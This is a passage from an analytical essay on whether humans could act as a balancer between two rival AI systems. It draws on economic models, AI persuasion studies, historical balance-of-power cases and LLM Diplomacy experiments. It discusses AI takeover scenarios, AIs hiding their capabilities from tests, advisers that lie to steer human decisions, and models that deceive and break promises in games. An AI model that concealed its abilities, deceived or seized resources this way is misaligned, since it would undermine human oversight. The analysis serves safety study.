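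In the paper's example, an AI gets 5,000 once for attacking peaceful humans and 3 for each exchange with them, so trade is worth more after 1,667 exchanges if the AI doesn't prefer having things sooner. If it does, trade is worth more only if the AI values each exchange at more than 99.94 percent of the one before. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year and still gain more from trade, so the condition isn't very demanding. Peace still depends on trust, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is to attack too.

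The argument also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AIs become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time. An AI might likewise hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for something more valuable.

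Whether an AI would hire a person depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose a repair takes a robot 2 kilowatt-hours of energy and an hour on a scarce chip. A person doing the same repair needs no chip but uses 20 kilowatt-hours in food, heating and transport. An AI with plenty of energy and few chips would hire the person, while an AI short of energy would use the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. They add that a powerful AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors. A and B are competing for energy as well as hardware, so the argument that AIs would hire people applies poorly to their rivalry unless energy becomes abundant.

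Comparative advantage guarantees only that human work has some value. Mohseni answers that for humans to live as well as before, their work must be worth more than the resources they need to do so.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about trade. Each agent in its model divides its money between its own products and other agents' products. Buying from another agent may bring better goods, but the buyer may not get the money back. Suppose B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and gets the satisfaction per dollar that its own products provide. If A spends everything on B's products, it holds half the money on average, so B's products must be at least twice as good for A to do as well.

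A superintelligence that gained less than this from human products would buy nothing from humans. Humans who kept buying from it would eventually run out of money, so they would stop too. In some of the model's equilibria with three or more agents, the most powerful agents contribute nothing to the weaker ones. Humans would at least keep an economy of their own, since nobody in the model can seize anyone else's resources. The model also fixes how much satisfaction each dollar buys, so humans can't win back customers by cutting prices.

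Humans could slow the loss of their economic role by keeping some essential work in human hands, though growth would be slower. They could also make conflict more damaging to AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. It would have this effect in Mohseni's model, but an accident or a false alarm could set it off. Salib and Goldstein would also let courts stop recognizing the contracts and property of AIs that build up the ability to harm humans, but this penalty would work only on AIs that still need courts.

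### Competing for human approval

While A and B need human support, they have a reason to compete for it with arguments as well as payments, and the arguments that win may not be true. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. For each product, election candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another AI played 20 people, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. The model then learned from the winning message and, in the version of the training shown in the table, from the audience's comments too.

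| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

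Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales messages in 520 of 925 comparisons, but El and Zou didn't repeat this check for elections or social media. Neither model could reply to the other's message, so the experiment doesn't test Brin's hope that rivals would expose each other's lies.

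Much stronger models already persuade better than people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants how far they agreed with a British policy, had them chat with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and asked again. The table compares the change in their agreement, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, with the change among people who chatted about something unrelated.

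| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI also outperformed canvassers when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, raising donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

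Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a government that had already signed an agreement might not be able to undo it when the effect wore off.

Covert persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force people into such conversations, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

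Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects this power to be hard to turn into real influence.

This is more reassuring about ordinary chatbot users than about a standoff. Officials bargaining with A and B would have to listen to their arguments, which would put them in the openly persuasive condition every day.

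Persuasion from both sides might partly cancel out, but the rivals may not be equally good at it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. Taken together, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If the stronger AI is also more persuasive, humans will tend to support it when keeping the contest undecided requires them to support the weaker one.

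Warning people about AI persuasion may reduce its effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 British political issues studied, by at least 2 points each, while a plain label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection from a short general warning. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, a similar disclosure made no detectable difference. Warnings may work less well when the AI has strong evidence.

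Corrections are another defence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but that later corrections reversed the increase. B would have good reason to correct A's false claims. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much less able to mislead, but humans couldn't count on A or B to follow such an instruction.

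### Playing human groups against each other

In the example so far, humans have bargained as one party, but A and B would deal with many governments, companies and publics. Suppose three countries can each supply the chips an AI needs, A and B need one supplier each, and a country without a deal is left with 20 units. One country will be left out, and each will undercut the others to avoid being that one, so all three will accept little more than 20, however much the chips are worth to A and B. Mohseni proves a similar result for a single AI that can choose among identical human groups. If the three countries sold together, the AIs would have to bid against each other instead.

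Human groups also differ in what they control. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about humans. For the rest to stay above theirs when the AI is only half independent, its alignment must be 0.81. This gap comes from the assumption that the rest also have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, "humans" could keep the deciding role even if very few people held it.

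Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model what division costs in an open struggle. A movement that wants to stop AI from replacing human work has *m* parts, and the movement opposing it has *n*. The two sides fight one part against another, in a series of battles that works like the ten-unit contest. A side's chance in each battle depends on the strength of its individual parts. If the opposing movement has *s* times the total strength and *r* = *sm*/*n*, the pro-human movement's chance of winning overall is:

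(1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m* + *n*))

When *r* = 1, the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*). Splitting up lets a movement lose more battles before it is beaten, but makes it more likely to lose each one. The table shows the pro-human movement's chances against a united opponent.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Opponent equally strong | Opponent twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 43% | 24% |
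| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |

Groups may stay divided even though unity would help them. Suppose victory would bring a group one unit of benefit a year, and uniting two groups raises their chance of winning from 43 to 50 percent. That improvement is worth about 1.4 units to a group that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, but only about 0.3 to one that discounts it at 20 percent. If joining means giving up one unit, only the first group will agree, and in this model any member can veto unity. Park and Tegmark add that groups also hold back if they underestimate the harm, expect to gain from the other side's victory, or think the outcome is already certain.

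In the model, however, all the pro-human groups face the same opponent, a movement of people and companies. The model doesn't cover rival AIs that each try to win over a different human group. AI A could offer one country a better deal than it would get from human unity, and AI B could do the same for another. Both countries could accept without being short-sighted or mistaken.

Such offers would be harder to make if the countries agreed on common terms for dealing with AI systems, especially if they shared the proceeds so that none gained by leaving the agreement. A single human negotiator would bargain better, but A or B would then need to persuade or corrupt only that person. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to the terms would reduce this risk, though it would make decisions slower.

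### Relying on AI to judge who is ahead

Humans could keep all their leverage and still lose control over how they use it. If A and B became too complex for people to assess, humans would need AI advice on which one was behind. An adviser loyal to A could then get humans to help A just by saying that B was ahead.

People may not notice that the advice is bad. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser was told to win a participant's trust and argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. The researchers planned to tell participants the correct answer afterwards, but in a standoff, humans might not learn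 it until one side had won.

Several advisers are better than one only if they are independent. If three honest advisers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If A controls one of them and makes it always give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64 percent of the time. Humans would then do better to ask one adviser they knew to be honest.

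Testing the systems directly can also fail, because a capable AI may hide its ability. In Mohseni's model, humans would stop an AI they knew was highly capable, so such an AI hides its ability if it expects to gain more than it loses by hiding. If carrying on is worth 100 to the AI and tests catch concealment 30 percent of the time, it will accept a loss of up to 70 to hide. Well-aligned AIs hide too, so humans can't tell from concealment which ones are dangerous. Mohseni recommends not basing a decision to halt an AI on capability alone. A balancer can't easily follow this advice, because its whole task is to help whichever side is less capable.

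In this model, an AI caught hiding fares no worse than an honest one, but humans could change that by adding a penalty. If tests caught half of all attempts and a caught AI lost 150, hiding would bring an average loss of 25, even if the attempt itself required no resources. Humans would need to be able to penalize A without letting B win.

Tools for checking advice might also slow the loss of human judgement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests a chat interface that marks manipulative tactics in advice from an AI with a hidden incentive. Human experts could also practise estimating the strength of AI systems without AI help, and compare their estimates with the advisers' while the systems are still simple enough for people to check. These comparisons would show which advisers had been reliable so far, but an adviser working for A could give honest advice for years and lie only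 when the contest was close.

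## What happened to balances of power and third parties in history

A single state has ruled all of China for about 72 percent of the time since 221 BCE. This fits poorly with balance-of-power theory, the best-known reason to expect rivals to stay divided. The theory holds that when one state threatens to dominate, the others combine to stop it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, its most influential modern defender, thought this pattern held in every century we know about.

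### How often one power dominated

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, checked Waltz's claim against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. Most earlier evidence came from modern Europe, the place that scholars had built the theory to explain. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, a companion book, cover cases from the Assyrian empire to the Americas between 1400 and 1800. They use these definitions:

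- A group of states forms a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account.
- A balance is a distribution of power with two or more leading states.
- Hegemony is effective control over another state's foreign policy. A system is mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it politically and militarily.
- A state is balancing only if it acts to check the power that might dominate everyone. Joining that power against a troublesome neighbour doesn't count.

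The usual outcome in these cases was hegemony. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency toward balance. But divided systems were also common. A blog summary of the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that balancing played a role about half the time.

Hegemony in this sense is also milder than outright victory. Under Ming China's authority, Korea and Vietnam mostly kept their own governments. People might be able to keep theirs under a dominant AI, but only if it prioritized deference over energy and hardware.

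Levine and Modica's model predicts that one side usually ends up with everything. They collected figures on how long single states ruled whole regions. The last column of the table gives the average length of the periods when no single state ruled the whole region.

| Region | Period | Time under one ruler | Divided periods | Average length of a divided period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to the present | 72% | 5 | 125 years |
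| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 87% | 2 | 105 years |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 84% | 2 | 96 years |

These figures somewhat overstate how common dominance was, because each period starts around the time somebody united the region. Rival states had fought over China for at least 435 years before 221 BCE. If we include those years, China's share falls from 72 to about 60 percent.

Levine and Modica recognize two large exceptions, India and Europe after the fall of the western Roman Empire, and attribute both to interference by well-protected outsiders. Central Asian armies repeatedly invaded India from behind deserts and mountains, and first Scandinavia and then England intervened in Europe from across the sea. Levine and Modica also mention an argument that the Catholic Church helped keep Europe divided, which would make it a rare third party that relied mostly on authority instead of armies.

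The Korean War is a more recent example of outsiders reversing a victory. In September 1950, North Korea was close to controlling the whole peninsula when United Nations forces landed and drove its army back. Their success then brought China into the war on the northern side, and the war became a stalemate.

### Replies from balance-of-power theorists

One reply is that the theory was never meant to apply everywhere. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, find that European states often allied against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. At sea, over the last five centuries, coalitions against the leading power were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory.

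In an earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson report that even with land powers in Europe, great powers balanced against those approaching hegemony but not against weaker leaders. In Levine and Modica's model, help works best early, so a balancer that waits until a power approaches hegemony starts late.

The finding about sea powers may also apply to AI. If one system grew by selling useful services instead of seizing its rivals' hardware, other systems and governments might prefer to trade with it. By the time it was strong enough to seize the hardware too, a coalition might be unable to stop it.

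In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon thinks the strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the historical evidence. He thinks a weak version is defensible if it separates the claim that states feel pressure to balance from the prediction that a balance will result. The theory remains in use. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, applies it to other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats.

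The weak version gives little reassurance to people who need the balance to last, because B and other AI systems might sincerely try to stop A and still fail.

### The states that failed to unite against Qin

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why threatened states may not combine effectively. Stopping a would-be hegemon benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so each state would prefer the others to do the fighting. States may disagree about which power is the real threat, and opposing one may help another. The rising power can also buy off coalition members one at a time. Reforms that would let a state keep up often hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

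*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) traces the balance of power in ancient China from 656 BCE. For about three centuries, the system worked roughly as Waltz would expect. Five states in turn tried to dominate it, and all of them failed because of alliances, overexpansion or internal struggles.

Qin, a state on the western edge, was weaker than the leading powers for most of this time. Hui suggests it acted as a balancer. The rivals Jin and Chu both sought its support between 632 and 546 BCE, and in 505 it saved Chu from conquest by Wu.

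In 356 BCE, Qin began reforms that extended its government to individual households. It granted land to all registered men, taxed most of what they produced beyond subsistence, drafted them into the army and chose officials by merit. The table shows how Qin's behaviour changed.

| Period | Wars involving great powers | Wars that Qin started |
|---|---|---|
| 656 to 357 BCE | 161 | 11 (7%) |
| 356 to 221 BCE | 95 | 51 (54%) |

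Qin won 47 of those 51 wars. Other states responded with an alliance in only eight of the wars, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. Meanwhile, its six main rivals spent much of their strength fighting one another. They did so in 27 of the 95 wars in the later period, and Qin often invaded while they were busy.

Qin also broke up alliances by deception. In 312 BCE, it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his ally Qi. He agreed, but Qin gave him only six *li*. In anger, he attacked Qin twice and lost 600 *li* and two cities, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BCE, an alliance under a single commander did defeat Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the court of Wei, the commander's home state, to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance collapsed.

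The six states may have recognized the danger too late. Until 284 BCE, Qi looked at least as threatening as Qin, and Qin helped turn the others against Qi. An alliance crushed Qi that year, which left Qin as the obvious threat. By 257 BCE, Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six could no longer match it even together. That left about 27 years in which the threat was clear and a united response might still have been enough. Hui warns against treating 257 BCE as an exact cutoff, since the alliance of 247 BCE still defeated Qin. Qin conquered the six one after another between 230 and 221 BCE.

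With fewer rivals, it may be easier to see whom to oppose. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of historical systems with three great powers, claims that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, that such systems are especially warlike, and that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. During China's Three Kingdoms period in the third century CE, the weaker states Shu and Wu stayed allied against Wei for about forty years. Wei then conquered Shu, the weakest of the three, in 263, and Wei's successor state conquered Wu in 280. An alliance of B and humans against A might likewise last long and still end with A defeating them separately.

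### Why Europe stayed divided

European rulers wanted to dominate one another too. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argues that the period's major powers talked constantly about balance while trying to break up or destroy their rivals. Their main constraint was a shortage of money. They had large debts, expensive mercenary armies, and tax systems that protected the clergy and nobility. The result often resembled a balance, though hardly anyone had aimed for one.

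Hui gives a similar explanation for the two centuries before that. France and the Habsburgs hired armies from private contractors, borrowed on terms that gave lenders future tax revenue, and sold government offices. This brought in soldiers and cash quickly but weakened the state over time. Armies mutinied when rulers couldn't pay them, and the winners of a war often couldn't govern what they had taken.

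The French Revolution removed many of these obstacles, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating Europe as Qin had dominated China. But he still relied on allies for about half of the 600,000 soldiers who invaded Russia in 1812, whereas Qin raised 600,000 from its own population to attack Chu. The French half of Napoleon's army was 1.2 percent of France's population of about 25 million. Qin's army was at least 3 percent of its population, since all the Chinese states together had about 20 million people.

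Levine and Modica explain Europe's division by the help outsiders gave to the losing side. If they are right, humans might be able to do the same in a standoff among AIs. Hui and Sofka's explanation is less encouraging. They attribute the division to would-be conquerors being badly organized and nearly bankrupt, in which case a contest between efficient AI systems would probably look more like ancient China. The two explanations are compatible, though. Britain, for example, had more effect against Napoleon because he depended on allies who could desert him.

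### Britain and the losing side

Levine and Modica date British efforts to prevent one power from dominating continental Europe to the rise of Spain after 1492. Britain repeatedly changed sides to support whoever was losing. In 1904, for instance, it joined with France, its enemy for much of the previous thousand years, because Germany had become the greater danger.

The sea and a strong navy protected Britain, and it had money to fund other countries' armies. Hui emphasizes Britain's system of public credit, which let the government borrow heavily from its own population without giving up control of its taxes. This wealth helped Britain draw away Napoleon's allies.

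Britain also gained from balancing. At the Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders after Napoleon's defeat, it acquired colonies that supplied raw materials, bought its goods and served as naval bases, according to the Mariners' Museum's *The Congress of Vienna and British Offshore Balancing Strategy* (2024). With power on the mainland divided among four large states, Britain could concentrate on its interests overseas.

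Britain sought a balance of power in Europe but not elsewhere. In the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, it paid Prussia to hold out against a much larger coalition that included France, while it set out to destroy the French position in North America and succeeded. A successful balancer may therefore be close to dominance somewhere else. Britain had such a second arena, but humans are unlikely to have one in which they are stronger than AI systems A and B.

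British help gradually became too small to decide the largest wars. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that new powers from the edges of the system, especially Russia and the United States, repeatedly restored the European balance. Both were needed to defeat Germany in the Second World War. They then became the main rivals, and Britain, which had been a balancer for roughly 450 years, was an ally of the United States.

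### Persia and the Greek cities

Persian armies invaded mainland Greece in 490 and 480 BCE and failed both times. Later, Persia found it could protect its interests more cheaply by paying Greeks to fight one another. In 412 BCE, it began to fund Sparta's war against Athens. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenian exile Alcibiades advised the Persian governor Tissaphernes to let the two sides wear each other out, and for several years Persian support was unreliable enough to have roughly that effect.

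Then Cyrus, a Persian prince with plans of his own, gave Sparta enough money to replace the fleets it lost. Sparta won outright in 404 BCE. Within a few years, Spartan troops were fighting Persia in what is now western Turkey.

Persia responded by sending money to Sparta's enemies in Greece. A Persian fleet with an Athenian among its commanders destroyed Spartan naval power in 394 BCE, and Persian money helped rebuild the walls of Athens. When Athens became too strong again, Persia supported Sparta again. In 386 BCE, Persia dictated a peace that gave it the Greek cities on the Asian mainland.

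Persia could recover from its mistake of helping Sparta too much against Athens, which surrendered in 404 BCE, because Persia was too large for Sparta to conquer and Sparta had refused its allies' demand to destroy Athens, leaving a rival to rebuild. Humans who gave one AI system too much help against another might have neither advantage. The stronger system could turn on them immediately, and it might delete its rival instead of leaving it weakened.

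Persia's policy kept Greece divided for about 75 years, but it also weakened the states that might have stopped Macedon, a kingdom to the north that had mattered much less when the payments began. Philip of Macedon ended the division by defeating Athens and Thebes in 338 BCE and bringing most of Greece under his leadership. His son Alexander invaded Persia four years later and had overthrown its ruling dynasty by 330.

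### The Haudenosaunee between Britain and France

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, later six, whose land lay between French Canada and the English colonies, mostly in what is now New York State. In 1701, after heavy losses in decades of war, they made peace with the French and their Native allies at Montreal and renewed their own ties with the English at Albany.

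For most of the next half century, the confederacy as a whole tried to stay neutral between the two empires, though some of its members fought. Its position was close to that of the courted third party Simmel described. Both empires offered it gifts and trade, and both had reason to fear driving it to the other side, because it had skilled warriors, influence over other Native nations and control of important routes between the Atlantic coast and the Great Lakes.

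The confederacy's position depended on a balance between Britain and France that it could not maintain. By the 1750s, the British colonies had more than a million people and French Canada had fewer than 100,000. In 1759, as Britain began to win the war, hundreds of Haudenosaunee warriors joined its successful attack on Fort Niagara. France gave up Canada in 1763.

Joining Britain was understandable, because once the Haudenosaunee could no longer save France, neutrality would only have antagonized the winner. But Britain's victory removed the reason to court them. By 1763 the British commander in North America had already cut back on gifts to Native nations, and settlers kept taking land. The confederacy split during the American Revolution, and American troops burned dozens of its towns. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave up its claims to the region without mentioning its Native allies.

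Humans could face the same choice. If A pulled too far ahead of B for human help to matter, people might support A in the hope of better treatment, and so lose their bargaining power sooner.

### What made third parties last

The four third parties below differ greatly in how well protected and how strong they were.

| Third party | Protection | Strength compared with the contestants | Approximate time in the role | What ended it |
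|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sea and a navy | Often comparable | 450 years | Larger powers took over |
| Qin, between Jin and Chu | Distance | Weaker, but a substantial state | 86 years | Jin and Chu made peace |
| Persia | The sea and its own size | Much richer | 75 years | Macedon defeated the Greek cities |
| Haudenosaunee | Little | Much weaker | 60 years | Britain defeated France |

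The best-protected balancer lasted by far the longest, and the weakest lasted the shortest. Even the Haudenosaunee kept the role for about two generations, which supports the case for a temporary standoff more than for a permanent one. But four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and historians could dispute most of the dates.

Protection depends on technology as well as geography. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. The Aegean helped keep Persia out of Greece, but the Romans used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, but they did not stop the Medes from uniting Iran. Similarly, an offline data centre might protect humans from today's AI systems but not from later ones.

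Resources matter partly because a strong third party can recover from mistakes, as Persia could. The United States is in an even better position between Egypt and Israel. Levine and Modica describe how it has supplied both armies since the Camp David accords of 1978, while the two watch each other across a border where any violation would quickly bring intervention. The United States is an ocean away and far stronger than either side. Humans would be trying to play the same role among AI systems from a much weaker position.

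Newcomers could help or harm a balancer. Russia and the United States joined the side that Britain wanted to save, while Macedon defeated all sides. Qin faced no newcomer strong enough to stop its final conquests. Most newcomers in history came from outside, but new AI systems come from developers who need computing hardware. If A and B controlled nearly all of that hardware, they could keep newcomers from appearing.

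### The comparison with colonized peoples

The AI forecaster Kokotajlo compares humans to the peoples Europeans colonized. Europeans fought one another constantly, yet they divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America. Kokotajlo imagines Native Americans who expect to be safe if they register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. That plan would have failed disastrously. Kokotajlo expects AIs to find a similar way to cut humans out, even if the AIs have different goals and owners and compete furiously.

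Kokotajlo sees this as part of a longer pattern. Hunter-gatherers cooperate in ways that would baffle a tiger, and farming societies could raise armies on a scale that would baffle hunter-gatherers. In each case, the better-coordinated group could act together against outsiders but was still not at peace internally. Kokotajlo suggests this may be because the group also faces harder coordination problems in its larger and more complicated world.

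There is good evidence that rivals can show restraint toward each other without showing it toward anyone else. Hui notes that Europeans used brutal tactics against colonial populations that they rarely used against one another. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African rulers. In 1900, eight rival powers jointly sent troops to China to defeat the Boxer Rebellion.

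Critics of Ruthenis's similar comparison object that colonial powers mostly competed with each other. Some local rulers used that competition well. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region alone, because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Siam stayed independent but gave up large territories to both. Ethiopia bought weapons from several European countries and used them to defeat Italy in 1896.

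These exceptions show that a third party can survive among hostile empires, but they are few, and Siam's survival depended on an agreement between its neighbours that Siam did not control. It also helped that each empire cared more about avoiding trouble with the other than about gaining Siam's central region. Humans would be in that position only if A and B could easily do without the resources people use.

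Another objection is that colonized peoples faced disadvantages that humans facing AI systems might not. Epidemics killed much of the population of the Americas. Europeans usually came from home countries that nobody in the colonies could attack, and they recruited local allies from peoples who were already enemies. Humans build the AI systems and the hardware they run on, and at first could shut both down. This is an advantage, but most of it disappears once the systems have escaped human control, and the case of A and B begins after that has happened.

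Europeans didn't need a grand agreement among themselves to colonize most of the world. Each empire only needed weak neighbours that were easier to rob than its strong rivals. The comparison with AIs therefore doesn't depend on their solving the commitment problem. Two AIs could remain enemies while each took human resources to strengthen itself.

Colonial rule eventually ended almost everywhere. Kaufman and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jackson's view that nationalism and growing acceptance of national self-determination were critical to this. But colonial governments depended on local workers, soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, while AI systems might not need people to do this work.

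### Contestants that copy themselves

Conquerors have usually had trouble governing distant places. Their power declined with distance, their governors could rebel, and taxes often didn't cover the cost of occupation. Kaufman and colleagues treat administrative skill as an important influence on how easily a conqueror can use the gains from one conquest to make the next. Qin needed generations of reform before it could turn defeated states into ordinary provinces.

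An AI might be able to do this from the start. If A captured a data centre, it could install copies of itself that already knew their work and probably shared its goals. Distance would matter little to software. The weaknesses that protected European states from one another would mostly disappear. Copies that learned separately for a long time might diverge, but A could presumably replace them more easily than an emperor could replace a disloyal general.

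The same ability could make dominance last longer, because an AI that ran its own factories and power stations would not depend on people who could rebel or mutiny, as China's rulers did. Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, 15 years after uniting China, because heavy taxes and forced labour had driven people to rebel. Levine and Modica describe a revolt in Wuhan in 1911 that started when a rebel injured himself with his own bomb. Soldiers mutinied to prevent executions, and the Chinese empire fell less than a year later.

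The speed of AI systems would also shorten every period in these cases. If A and B could get through a year of historical rivalry in a week, the 27 years in which Qin's rivals might have united would become about six months. The Haudenosaunee would have kept their role for a little over a year, and Britain for less than nine years. Nobody knows whether AI systems would move at that rate, but human governments would still need months or years to negotiate an alliance.

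Quick copying could help the losing side too. Qin's rivals knew a good deal about its reforms, which it had largely borrowed from them, but their nobles and officials had reasons to resist changes that reduced their power. B would face no such resistance, so it could adopt A's methods as soon as it learned of them, provided it still had enough hardware to use them.

Humans who still controlled enough chips could also train a third system, C, to oppose whichever of A and B was ahead. Historical balancers could not create a new power this way, and Britain had to wait for Russia and the United States to grow. Humans would have to be careful about how strong they made C, because it could defeat both rivals and then turn on humans, as Macedon turned on Persia.

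## What AI systems have done in many-sided games and in groups

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers compete for control of Europe, and a power that gets well ahead gives the other six a reason to unite against it. Researchers have had language models play Diplomacy and several other games with three or more sides, and the results offer some direct evidence on whether AI systems oppose a leader. Other experiments bear on whether AI systems keep competing when they could gain from competing less.

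### Coalitions in Diplomacy

*AI Diplomacy*, a project of the media company Every, has 18 language models take turns playing the seven powers. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to own 18 wins. Players negotiate in private or in public, then submit secret orders that take effect at the same time. No rule enforces promises. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so a power often needs another's support to take a defended position.

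Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes one of the project's games in which OpenAI's o3 organized a coalition against Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, when Germany looked likely to win. It says o3 also secretly protected Germany from elimination. Humans trying to keep a contest undecided would want to do much the same, but o3 then used the position to win the game. Anthropic's Claude models kept seeking peace even when this meant certain defeat. Every chose these episodes because they were striking, so they don't show how often such coalitions form.

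In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, and the games stopped in the game year 1925 if nobody had won. After each round of negotiation, players rated their relations with one another from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). For every model except Claude Opus 4, these ratings fell steeply as a power gained territory.

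This could be the beginning of balancing, but the paper describes the ratings in two ways, in one place as the other powers' view of the growing power and in another as the growing power's view of everyone else. Only the first would be evidence of balancing, and even then bad ratings would not show that the other powers attacked the growing one.

Members of a coalition also have to keep their promises. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using another AI as the judge.

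| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Staying neutral | 10–30% |
| Not attacking, or defending | 19–49% |
| Attacking together | 60–78% |
| Supporting another power's units | 66–76% |

The models broke the promises that a coalition against a leader needs most. Some of these failures were probably due to incompetence, because the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

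Deception could also weaken a hostile coalition. In a separate test, all the other powers began as enemies of Turkey, which had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lying improved relations in 11 percent of attempts, and sending a fake command presented as binding did so in 31 percent. The same small model played every target, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

Outright victories were common in some versions. With basic instructions, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France. With instructions to play very aggressively, it won 9 of 10, so the other powers rarely stopped it. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a model trained specially for Diplomacy against six copies of one opponent, without negotiation. The model won 22 percent of games, survived without winning in 50 percent and was eliminated in 27 percent. If all seven players were equally good, each would win at most 14 percent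 on average. The reported results don't include wins by the six copies, so they can't be used to work out how often games stayed undecided.

### Games with one human and three AIs

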